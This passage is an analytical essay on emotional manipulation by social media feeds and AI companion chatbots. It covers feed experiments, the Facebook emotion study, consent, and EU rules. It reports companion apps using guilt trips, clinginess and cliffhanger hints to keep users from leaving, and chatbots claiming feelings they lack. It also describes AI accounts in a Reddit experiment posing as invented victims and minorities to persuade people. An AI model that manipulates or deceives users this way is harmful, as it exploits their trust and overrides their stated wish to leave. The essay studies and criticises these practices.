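A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared users' stated values with the values expressed in their feeds and also found a gap. According to an article in Stuff, the study covered 715 users, and X's algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. Stanford University (2026) reports that the feed drifted further from what users cared about as the algorithm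 got better at reading their behaviour.

Researchers have to change who sees hostile posts to find out what those posts do to people. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants had agreed to take part, unlike the users in Facebook's 2014 experiment on moods. A browser extension reordered the participants' feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that had at least four.

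Participants' feeds did not change for the first three days. For the next seven, one experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed, while a second added flagged posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feed stayed the same. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had not removed any posts.

In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report that people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler. Both effects were only just statistically significant, but the researchers estimate that each equals about three years of change in American partisan feeling. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the experiment that reduced flagged posts and rose by about 5 in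 the one that increased them. Sadness changed in the same directions by slightly less.

A survey after the experiment no longer detected the effects on emotion, but it did detect the change in warmth. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which suggests that a reordered feed can change people's feelings without their knowing.

The experiments tested an order the researchers had chosen, so they don't show how much hostility X's own ranking causes. They do bear on whether a platform could avoid causing it, because neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month comparison in which another redesigned feed demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. But ProMarket's *How toxic content drives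 user engagement on social media* (2025) presents a browser-extension study that links toxic posts to higher engagement, so a company that avoids them may still lose some engagement.

Anger at a post that supports political violence may be fitting. Colder feelings towards the other party as a whole are less clearly fitting. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed, and someone who thinks worse of a whole party because of them is judging millions of people by a few. Alice makes a similar mistake when she judges her friends' lives by their photos from parties.

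### Goodbyes in companion apps

People often say goodbye to chatbots before they close the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and in about 12% of those in two other collections. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. A farewell shows that the user wants to leave, and the chatbot can still reply before they do.

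The researchers tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They used the real apps but had GPT-4o play the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Across these five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It focuses on well-being, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose.

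De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then had to send a prewritten farewell. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of the tactics, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people only read a farewell and a reply from a fictional app, then rated, among other things, how inclined they would be to stop using it.

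| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages from the user | Further seconds in the chat | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something still to come | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Acts as if it could stop the user leaving | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
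| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it will suffer if the user leaves | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than the neutral goodbye did. The most effective was a hint, in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing before the participant left. Participants then stayed about six times as long as after the neutral goodbye, but that was only 82 extra seconds. Some of the extra messages were almost unavoidable, since anyone who wants to hear the one more thing has to ask what it is. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving.

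The researchers asked participants how angry, curious and guilty they had felt after the reply, and whether they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics, probably because people wrote back to complain, but it didn't explain the extra time. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects, so guilt apparently wasn't why Jessie's attempts at a guilt trip kept people in the chat.

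That may be because they had only just met her. A user who has confided in a companion for a year could react differently. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but the experiment didn't test the appeals to guilt.

The hint clearly fails the fittingness test. Curiosity is fitting only if there is something worth hearing, and the researchers wrote Jessie's line in advance, regardless of what the conversation was about, so there may have been nothing to hear. The test works less well for the reply in which Jessie grabs the user by the arm. Anger is a fitting response to that, and it was part of what kept people writing. If the reply wrongs them, it does so by resisting their stated wish to leave rather than by causing an unfitting emotion.

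User backlash seems unlikely to remove the most effective tactic, the hint. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it didn't make them significantly more inclined to quit the app, speak badly of it or think its maker deserved a lawsuit. They were much more inclined to quit an app that acted clingy or said it needed them, and to warn others about it. After the first experiment, some participants complained on Reddit that Jessie had been clingy and possessive.

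De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the companies intended these tactics or whether they arose in training. The most common tactic in the apps was one of the least effective in the experiment, which would be surprising if the companies had carefully tuned their farewells to keep people talking. Still, Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics.

A single conversation cannot show how a companion affects people over weeks. One set of farewells came from an earlier study by De Freitas and others, in which 314 people talked to a companion running on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. That research found that companions can reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. A companion can therefore help a user and still manipulate her when she tries to leave. A week is too short to tell whether the relief lasts or turns into dependence. Users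 can become strongly attached. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users described reactions much like grief.

### Other people's feelings and the companion's own

The anger in the ranked posts on Twitter came from the people who wrote them, most of whom presumably felt it. A feed selects among such posts, and a reader's emotions are misplaced mainly when the selection is unrepresentative. An AI companion expresses feelings towards the user as its own, and her emotional response is misplaced if the companion doesn't have those feelings.

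Alice could correct her impression of her friends by asking a few of them how they had spent the week. She has no similar way to find out whether the chatbot was really concerned about her, because if she asks, the answer will come from the same system that expressed the concern.

A companion chatbot can also ask its user for reassurance, as when it says "I need you", whereas an angry post on X doesn't require a reader to do anything for its author. Some people reassured the chatbot Jessie after only a brief acquaintance. Among those who kept writing after it begged them not to leave, 54% replied politely, and one participant told Jessie it had been "more than enough".

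A platform can imitate this to some extent, for instance by notifying Alice that her friends have missed her. But that claim is about real people, and she can check it.

### Whether expressing a feeling can be deception

A chatbot that tells Alice it cares about her deceives her if the claim is false, she believes it, and somebody meant her to.

Nobody knows for certain whether a language model feels anything, but some of what companion chatbots say is false either way. Alice's chatbot wrote that it had been thinking about how lonely her evenings sounded. Unless the product runs the model between conversations, this was false, because all that remained was a set of saved notes. Another of Jessie's lines from the apps, "I exist solely for you", is untrue of software that talks to many people. Even if a model did have feelings, such sentences would be poor evidence of them, because a model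 produces whatever its training and instructions make likely.

Most people probably know that a chatbot isn't sorry when it says it is sorry to hear about their cold, just as they know that a recording thanking them for their patience isn't grateful. That knowledge is a less convincing defense for products whose appeal depends on the apparent feeling. Replika advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares", so the company can hardly defend itself by saying that everyone knows the companion doesn't care.

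The farewell experiments don't show whether users believe a chatbot has feelings. Participants may have said goodbye politely because they thought Jessie could be hurt, or simply out of habit. One participant cheerfully told the chatbot that it was about to stop existing. People may also respond to an expression of feeling without believing the feeling is real, as when someone jumps at a horror film.

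Suppose Alice is like this, and is touched by the chatbot's concern although she would deny that it has any. The chatbot hasn't deceived her about its feelings, because she has no false belief about them. But her gratitude still doesn't fit, because nothing has been kind to her, and that gratitude may still lead her to buy two tickets. Her knowledge is a good defence against the charge of deception but a weaker one against manipulation.

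Another reply is that companion apps are like fiction. An actor who says "I love you" on stage isn't lying, and a play can make its audience cry without wronging them. Some companion apps openly offer role-play. For three of the six apps, De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random, and a character who grabs the user's arm may be playing a part. The hint that there is one more thing to say also resembles a television cliffhanger, which keeps people watching but which few would call deceptive. Some of the messages that the researchers counted as manipulative may therefore be acceptable to users who came for a story.

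But the comparison holds only while both sides know what is part of the story and what isn't. Alice's companion is less like a play than like an actor who stays in character afterwards and uses the audience's affection for his character to sell them insurance. Its concern may be make-believe, but her lonely evenings, her friend Brandon and the price of the tickets are real. She may have agreed to pretend that the chatbot is her friend, but she didn't agree to let the pretence influence how she spends her money.

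A much stricter view would rule out all such appeals. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that ideal persuasion in a democracy requires, among other things, that persuaders not appeal to emotions they don't share. A chatbot that feels nothing would break this rule whenever it appealed to emotion, even in an accurate warning about smoking.

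This seems too strict as a general rule for chatbots. An exhausted charity worker may describe a famine without feeling anything, and her listeners' pity is still appropriate because it is about the famine. A speaker's own feelings matter when the listener's emotion is about the speaker. Alice's warmth towards her companion is about the companion, so it matters a great deal whether the companion's concern is real. If the companion had instead made her worry about a lump, it would matter only whether the lump was suspicious.

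### Comparing the experiments

The sizes of these effects are as hard to compare as those in the experiments on beliefs and choices, and for similar reasons. In the experiment on conversation length, Jessie's hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, more than the hostile posts raised anger. But these are different emotions, and De Freitas and colleagues asked how participants had felt immediately after one particular sentence. The feed studies also measured feelings towards political opponents, and the companion study measured nothing equivalent.

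In a fairer experiment, researchers would ask people how long they meant to stay each time they opened a feed or a companion app. They could then compare the answers with how long people actually stayed, and ask the same questions about mood afterwards, over the same number of weeks. The current evidence that companion apps keep users who want to leave is more direct than any evidence from these feed experiments. One reason is that users don't announce when they are leaving a feed, so there is no record of when they wanted to stop scrolling.

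## What users consent to

Someone who says goodbye to a companion app has made it clear that she wants to stop, but it is harder to say what she agreed to when she installed it. Consent can make an otherwise objectionable act acceptable, as when a patient agrees to surgery. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, though they disagree about which influences are manipulative. For example, patients may be more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% survive it than if told that 10% die. It is unclear whether a surgeon who deliberately picks the first wording has manipulated his patient into agreeing.

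Alice's consent might therefore excuse the influence, or it might be invalid because of the influence. Two experiments on people who did not know they were taking part help to separate these possibilities. One changed a feed, and the other used AI-generated content.

### The Facebook emotion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) examined whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. It also considered a rival theory, that friends' happiness makes people feel worse by comparison, which is roughly what happens to Alice on Sharely.

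Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. One experiment reduced positive posts and the other reduced negative ones. Each time a user loaded her feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on her user ID. She could still find it on her friend's page, and it might appear the next time she loaded her feed. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

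When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Participants who posted that week wrote about 200 words each, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues acknowledged the effects were small but argued that they add up on a network of Facebook's size.

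People who saw fewer happy posts sounded slightly less happy, which counts against the theory about comparison. This is only weak evidence against the Sharely story, because word counts are a crude measure of mood and an envious person may well post something cheerful.

The controversy was mostly about consent. The researchers had written that their work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which all users accept when they open an account, and that this acceptance constituted "informed consent for this research". The journal soon published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it, Verma (2014) explained that Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that the project fell outside its ethics programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the American rules for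 research on human subjects. Verma defended the decision to publish but worried that the data collection might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

### AI-written comments on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted comments there from AI-run accounts.

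*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unpublished summary, reports that the team randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, language models saw only the post. In the personalised one, the models also received another model's guesses about the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the writer's last 100 posts and comments. The third treatment used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies and a language model chose among them. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

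404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison (2025) quotes instructions that prohibited lying about facts but allowed the model to invent a persona and past experiences. The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

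The researchers claimed that personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 9% for the third treatment and 3% for comments by ordinary members. The profiling therefore made no clear difference. The comparison with people is also less impressive than it looks, because the team analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts it commented on, excluding those that had since been deleted. If people who kept their opinion were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. Willison adds that the advantage may have come from inventing personal stories, which a human debater could do too.

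The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. Some reports say the outcry halted the experiment, but it stopped only the publication of the results. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

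The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal.

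Reddit later let the moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, and found that 42.9% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of trauma. It also found that 64.7% appealed to personal experience, and that 67.2% either claimed an identity or "targeted" one. The last figure is probably too high, because targeting was supposed to mean referring to the identity of the person addressed, but one of the published examples is a remark about teenagers in general.

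The analysis can't show whether the invented identities changed anyone's mind, and it compares the comments with earlier research on human debaters rather than with replies in the same discussions. But even if many of the labels are wrong, the accounts regularly used personas to argue, not just in a few lapses that the reviewers missed.

### Two different wrongs

The Facebook study changed which posts users saw on a service they knew, but the posts were real and came from their friends. On Reddit, AI accounts joined conversations posing as people, often with made-up life stories.

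The Reddit experiment deceived people on any ordinary definition. A forum member who learned everything about it would have to change his mind about whom he had been talking to and whether the assault that moved him had happened. A Facebook user who learned everything about the Facebook study would have to change her mind about why she had seen some posts and missed others. That study deceived users only if they believed that the feed showed them everything their friends posted, and Facebook was responsible for that belief.

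Generated content alone does not explain the difference. A paid human writer could have invented the same assault, and the AI accounts could have made the same arguments while labeled as AI. Alice's companion writes to her as the accounts wrote to forum members, but she knows it is a machine, so if it wrongs her, it must do so in some way other than hiding what it is.

### Research ethics or influence

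Platforms adjust their feeds every day without asking users. Kramer and colleagues presented their study as one of the tests that Facebook runs continually to improve its ranking. People outraged by the study may have objected to the research, the influence, or both.

*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) examined 2,790 comments on 20 news articles about Facebook's emotional contagion study. Some commenters objected to any experiment on Facebook users, and one pointed out that "lab rats get paid in chow". Others were more disturbed by what the study suggested about Facebook's power to manipulate people, and many had apparently not realised that the feed selected posts at all. Others thought the study was no big deal. People who comment on news articles aren't a representative sample of users, so the comments don't show how common each reaction was.

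One reason to hold researchers to a stricter standard than companies comes from the bioethicist Samia Hurst. She says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks even if the risks are low. By that standard, the tiny effects on Facebook do not excuse the lack of consent. But Hurst's reason applies only to studies and does not settle whether a company may do the same thing for profit.

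Imagining each case without the research helps separate the two objections. If Facebook had hidden the same posts for a week to keep people on the site, and had published nothing, nobody would have been an unwitting research subject, and only ordinary feed ranking would have remained. So either little else was wrong with the study, or the same complaint applies to the feed every day. If a political consultancy had posted the Reddit comments, they would still have swayed people with the testimony of invented victims. Research ethics therefore explains more of what was wrong on Facebook than on Reddit.

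The moderators of r/ChangeMyView made a similar distinction. They told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, but that the researchers in this case had manipulated members "rather than simply observing data". They contrasted the experiment with one by OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were.

A feed has to show posts in some order, but this does not justify every reason for choosing one, so it does not rule out manipulation by Facebook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a packed subway train. Passengers inevitably bump into each other, but a man may not use this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door. This does not show that Facebook's reason was a bad one, and curiosity about whether moods spread seems less objectionable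 than exploiting moods to sell tickets.

### Agreeing to be fooled or pushed

People sometimes want to be influenced in ways that would wrong them if they hadn't agreed to it. The audience at a magic show pays to be fooled about where a card is. A runner hires a strict coach and tells him to shout when she slows down and to ignore her excuses. On some definitions, the magician and the coach are both manipulators, but the audience and the runner agreed to be influenced this way.

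These agreements have limits. The magician who makes someone's watch vanish must give it back. The coach may shame the runner about her lap times, but he may not use shame to sell her his vitamins. She can also end the arrangement between sessions, when he isn't pressuring her.

Such cases are easier to judge if one asks what exactly the person has agreed to:

- **A service:** using a social network, attending a show or hiring a coach.
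- **A type of influence:** being fooled about cards, being shouted at while running or seeing advertisements chosen from one's browsing history.
- **A particular act of influence:** this trick, this insult on the tenth lap or this photo before this advertisement.

People can't knowingly agree to what someone hides from them. They can still agree to a type of influence when only the particular act is hidden, as a magic show's audience agrees to be tricked without knowing how. If the type is hidden too, they can agree only to use the service, which isn't informed consent to the influence. It is therefore a mistake to treat acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as consent to the emotion study.

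The Reddit case is more complicated because members of r/ChangeMyView had clearly invited people to try to change their minds. The researchers mentioned this in their defence, and they were partly right, since members had agreed to persuasion far more explicitly than Facebook users had agreed to an experiment on their moods. But members had agreed under rules that excluded undisclosed AI comments, and some of the arguments they received were AI comments written as invented characters.

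The researchers also argued in their defence that disclosure would have ruined the study. That is a good reason not to label each comment, but it doesn't justify hiding the type of influence. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report made this point using an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok. Citizens can agree that their army may keep war plans secret without seeing the plans. Similarly, the researchers could have asked members whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research. The commenter suspects that most would have refused, which would have been a reason not to run the experiment there.

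Laboratory studies show that people will agree to a type of influence without knowing the details. In the experiments behind *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that some of the information might be inaccurate, but not which claims were false. Those with whom the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory received a correction before they left. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants agreed to evaluate an AI assistant for Reddit and believed that they were looking at a live discussion, but ChatGPT had written the comments in advance. They had consented to the study, though apparently not to this sort of pretence. That seems a minor wrong, if it is one, since they had little at stake.

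| Case | Service | Type of influence | Particular act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic show | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strict coach | Yes | Yes | Usually, since she hears him doing it |
| Conspiracy experiments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Facebook emotion study | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Reddit experiment | The forum, but not the study | Arguments from people, but not from invented ones | No |

A company could try to get consent to a type of influence by describing it very broadly, as in "we may personalise your experience". That covers nearly everything a feed or chatbot could do, so the user learns almost nothing from it. A better test of consent is whether she would recognise the act, if she found out about it, as the sort of thing she had agreed to. Someone who learns how a card trick works may be disappointed but will not feel cheated. In a Guardian poll that Hallinan and colleagues cite, 61% of respondents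 said that the Facebook study had surprised them and 84% that they had lost trust in the network. The respondents were self-selected readers, but their surprise suggests that they had not learned from the policy what kind of thing to expect.

### Alice signs up

Suppose the company had said on its website that it designed Alice's companion to make users grow attached to it, and she had chosen it for that reason, because she wanted company in the evenings. In the other case, she joined Sharely to see what her friends were doing.

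Alice agreed to use Sharely knowing that it would show her advertisements, and perhaps that software would rank the posts. She did not agree to let Sharely use her envy to time the advertisements. Some laws now entitle users to a feed that does not rely on profiling, but someone who has never heard of this option does not consent to profiling by failing to use it.

With the companion, Alice agreed to a type of influence as well as a service. She therefore seems to have consented to more, and a defender of companion apps could argue that this makes their influence less objectionable than a feed's. The argument has some force. If Alice wanted to become fond of a chatbot and knew how the product worked, the company did not secretly cause her fondness. She may have made a poor choice, but that would not show that anyone manipulated her.

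Agreeing to become attached to a chatbot does not mean agreeing to every use of that attachment. Alice wanted company in the evenings. She did not ask the chatbot to bring up her loneliness to sell her tickets, or to argue when she says goodnight. She consented to more with the chatbot than she did on Sharely, but she did not agree to be sold tickets this way in either case.

### Consent after attachment

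Another reply to the defender of companion apps is that attachment weakens later consent. Alice renews her agreement to the service each time she opens the app, and she can withdraw it. When she signed up in January, she could easily have done without the chatbot. By June she may find it hard to stop, and her willingness to continue is partly a result of the influence that her consent is supposed to excuse.

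As it stands, this reply would also invalidate people's wish to keep their friends and spouses, since they are attached to them too. But a husband's love for his wife is a good reason to stay married. Alice's attachment might similarly be a reason to keep talking to the companion, at least if the conversations do her good.

The reply is stronger if the company uses Alice's attachment to make leaving harder, or if she wants to stop and can't. A friend who burst into tears whenever she got up to go home would put her in a similar position. Several companion apps do respond to farewells this way, but the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues do not show how many long-term users want to leave and feel unable to. The reply therefore describes a real risk but does not establish that the typical user's consent has become invalid.

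Knowing about the influence in advance may not protect a user. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,800 people, in which those who had been in a dispute discussed it with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw the same warning with a statement of the harm this can do. The warnings changed what participants thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. Someone who signs up for an AI companion believing she can discount its influence may therefore be wrong, though the experiment tested a single conversation about a dispute rather than a relationship with a companion.

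Being unable to resist a companion app's influence would not automatically invalidate a user's consent to it. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic that she won't be able to resist. But she knows this in advance, the effect wears off, and other people are responsible for her interests while she is unconscious. A companion app usually offers none of these protections. It could offer some of them by letting users set limits when they sign up, such as an end time for conversations, and by asking for separate permission before it recommends anything for a commission.

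The reply also applies to feeds. Alice has used Sharely for years, and its earlier rankings have partly shaped her habits and the accounts she follows, just as some users of X kept following activists its feed had shown them. But she stays mainly because her friends use Sharely. Her continued use is poor evidence that she accepts how it ranks posts, because she may put up with the ranking to hear from them.

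Sharely could solve this by asking Alice for separate consent to the ranking, since she could refuse it and still see her friends' posts. The companion's operator can also ask her separately about the commission, but not about the attachment, because that is what she signed up for.

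## How laws and developers' rules define manipulation

Alice did not consent to either system using her feelings to sell her tickets, but that does not make either practice illegal. Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is, so lawmakers and AI developers have written their own working definitions into their rules. Most of these definitions use some of the four criteria (concealment, intent, effect and consent), and several also require serious harm.

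### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, bans a short list of practices outright. Two of the bans, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), concern manipulation and have applied since February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The first ban has four elements, and a practice is illegal only if all four are present:

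- **Technique:** an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Objective or effect:** the techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or do so anyway.
- **Distortion:** they appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
- **Significant harm:** the result causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

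The Act does not define the three kinds of technique. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets them in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission first proposed banning only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final Act therefore also covers open manipulation, where people know that something is trying to influence them but cannot resist it. An AI system that used guilt as openly as Janice's father did could meet the first element.

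Hidden influence still gets the most attention. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as influencing people who are unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. Most of its examples are flashing images and inaudible sounds, but one is "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that a person overlooks the rest. A long run of party photos, for example, might lead Alice to overlook her friends' quiet evenings. Read literally, the description would cover nearly every feed, since hardly anyone knows how the ranking affects their decisions. Courts may well read it more narrowly, and the Commission says the bans call for a narrow reading because the fines are so high.

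According to the Commission, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intends the manipulation. A system may have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned that people rate them more highly, whatever its developer wanted. The "objective" can be one that the system pursues implicitly, and if there is no objective, an effect is enough. This avoids the philosophical question of whether machines have intentions. The Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Neither of Alice's systems obviously qualifies for this exception, because both learned their approach from people's reactions.

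The European Commission borrows a test from consumer law to decide whether a technique distorts behaviour. Regulators ask whether the technique could impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects. If the system tailors its influence to one person, they can consider that person instead. They don't have to prove that a particular person would otherwise have acted differently. An informed decision also requires people to understand how the system might affect their behaviour, which is a demanding standard for anyone who uses a feed.

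The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's aims and lets people judge for themselves. Whether a technique is manipulative can depend on consent. A language-learning app, for example, may use subliminal techniques if it explains them and users freely choose it. Personalised recommendations count as persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have some control over it.

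Two of the Commission's examples come close to Alice's cases. In one, which the Commission calls manipulation, a company secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Sharely also chooses a moment when people like Alice are receptive, though it does not measure her emotions or raise the price. In the other, a chatbot uses advertisements that exploit users' emotional dependency, and the Commission treats this as having the objective of distorting their behaviour.

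Even so, Article 5(1)(a) almost certainly doesn't ban Sharely or the companion, because buying two concert tickets is not significant harm. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission expressly excludes from the ban manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm.

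Companion chatbots can fall on either side of this line. One of the guidelines' examples of psychological harm is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. An example of a permitted system is a companion that seems human and keeps users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The two apps might use the same techniques, in which case only the likely harm would distinguish them.

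Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban doesn't require the system to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, because those it protects may already find this harder. But it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The European Commission says that loneliness doesn't count, since anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may fall under the first ban. Article 5(1)(b) could therefore cover a companion that encouraged an unhealthy attachment in Alice if she were twelve, but it doesn't protect her as a lonely adult.

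### Undefined terms and slow harm

Some critics think the Act's key terms are too vague. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, made this complaint about a June 2023 draft and proposed definitions. They would identify manipulative techniques using the criteria of incentive, intent and covertness from Carroll and colleagues' definition, though they admit that guilt trips are a problem for the covertness requirement.

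The Commission's guidelines answer part of this criticism. They describe subliminal techniques much as Franklin and colleagues recommended, using a broad definition, and they likewise treat understanding the AI's influence as part of making an informed decision. But they describe manipulative techniques as ones that influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. A regulator can't apply this description without first deciding what undermines autonomy, which is much of what philosophers disagree about. Franklin and colleagues have a similar difficulty, because their conditions for an informed decision include the absence of manipulation.

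Their other main objection is that the Act protects behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what someone likes today and affect what she does only much later. This would make it hard to prosecute a case over the feed in the earlier example, which taught its user to enjoy angry posts. The European Commission says that distortion can include effects on opinions and beliefs, and that the harm need not be immediate. But the Act still requires a link from the technique to a decision and from the decision to significant harm, and these links are hard to prove after years of scrolling.

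Krook similarly argues that a chatbot could worsen a person's mental state over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant, and that the Act is unlikely to prevent this. In his view, telling users that they are talking to an AI isn't enough, since they can become attached to it anyway, and some evidence suggests that this disclosure even deepens their trust.

The guidelines recognise both problems. They say that psychological harm can build up over time, that regulators should consider cumulative effects, and that a labelled chatbot can still break the ban. So the Act's wording does not exclude slow harm. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot was a plausible cause of the harm, and someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may have been unwell for other reasons. Krook's criticism is therefore more convincing about enforcement than about the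 definition.

### Interfaces and ranking under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban does not depend on how much harm results. The Act's preamble calls such designs dark patterns and covers those that impair choice "on purpose or in effect", so a platform need not intend the effect. Its examples include making one option more prominent, repeating a request that the user has already refused, and making a service harder to cancel than to join.

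These examples concern buttons and menus. It is unclear whether the order of posts in a feed is part of an interface in this sense, so Article 25 may not apply to what Sharely did. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. If a dark pattern is likely to cause significant harm, the European Commission regards it as a manipulative technique under the AI Act too.

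Other articles require platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. For each advertisement, platforms must also tell users who paid for it and the main reasons they are seeing it. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer a version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling.

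Sharely could meet the first duty by stating that it ranks posts by predicted viewing time and clicks. That would tell Alice what kind of influence to expect, but not that party photos tend to come before concert advertisements. A feed without profiling would help more, since it couldn't select posts based on how people with profiles like hers respond to them. It might still show her many party photos if it ranked posts by general popularity.

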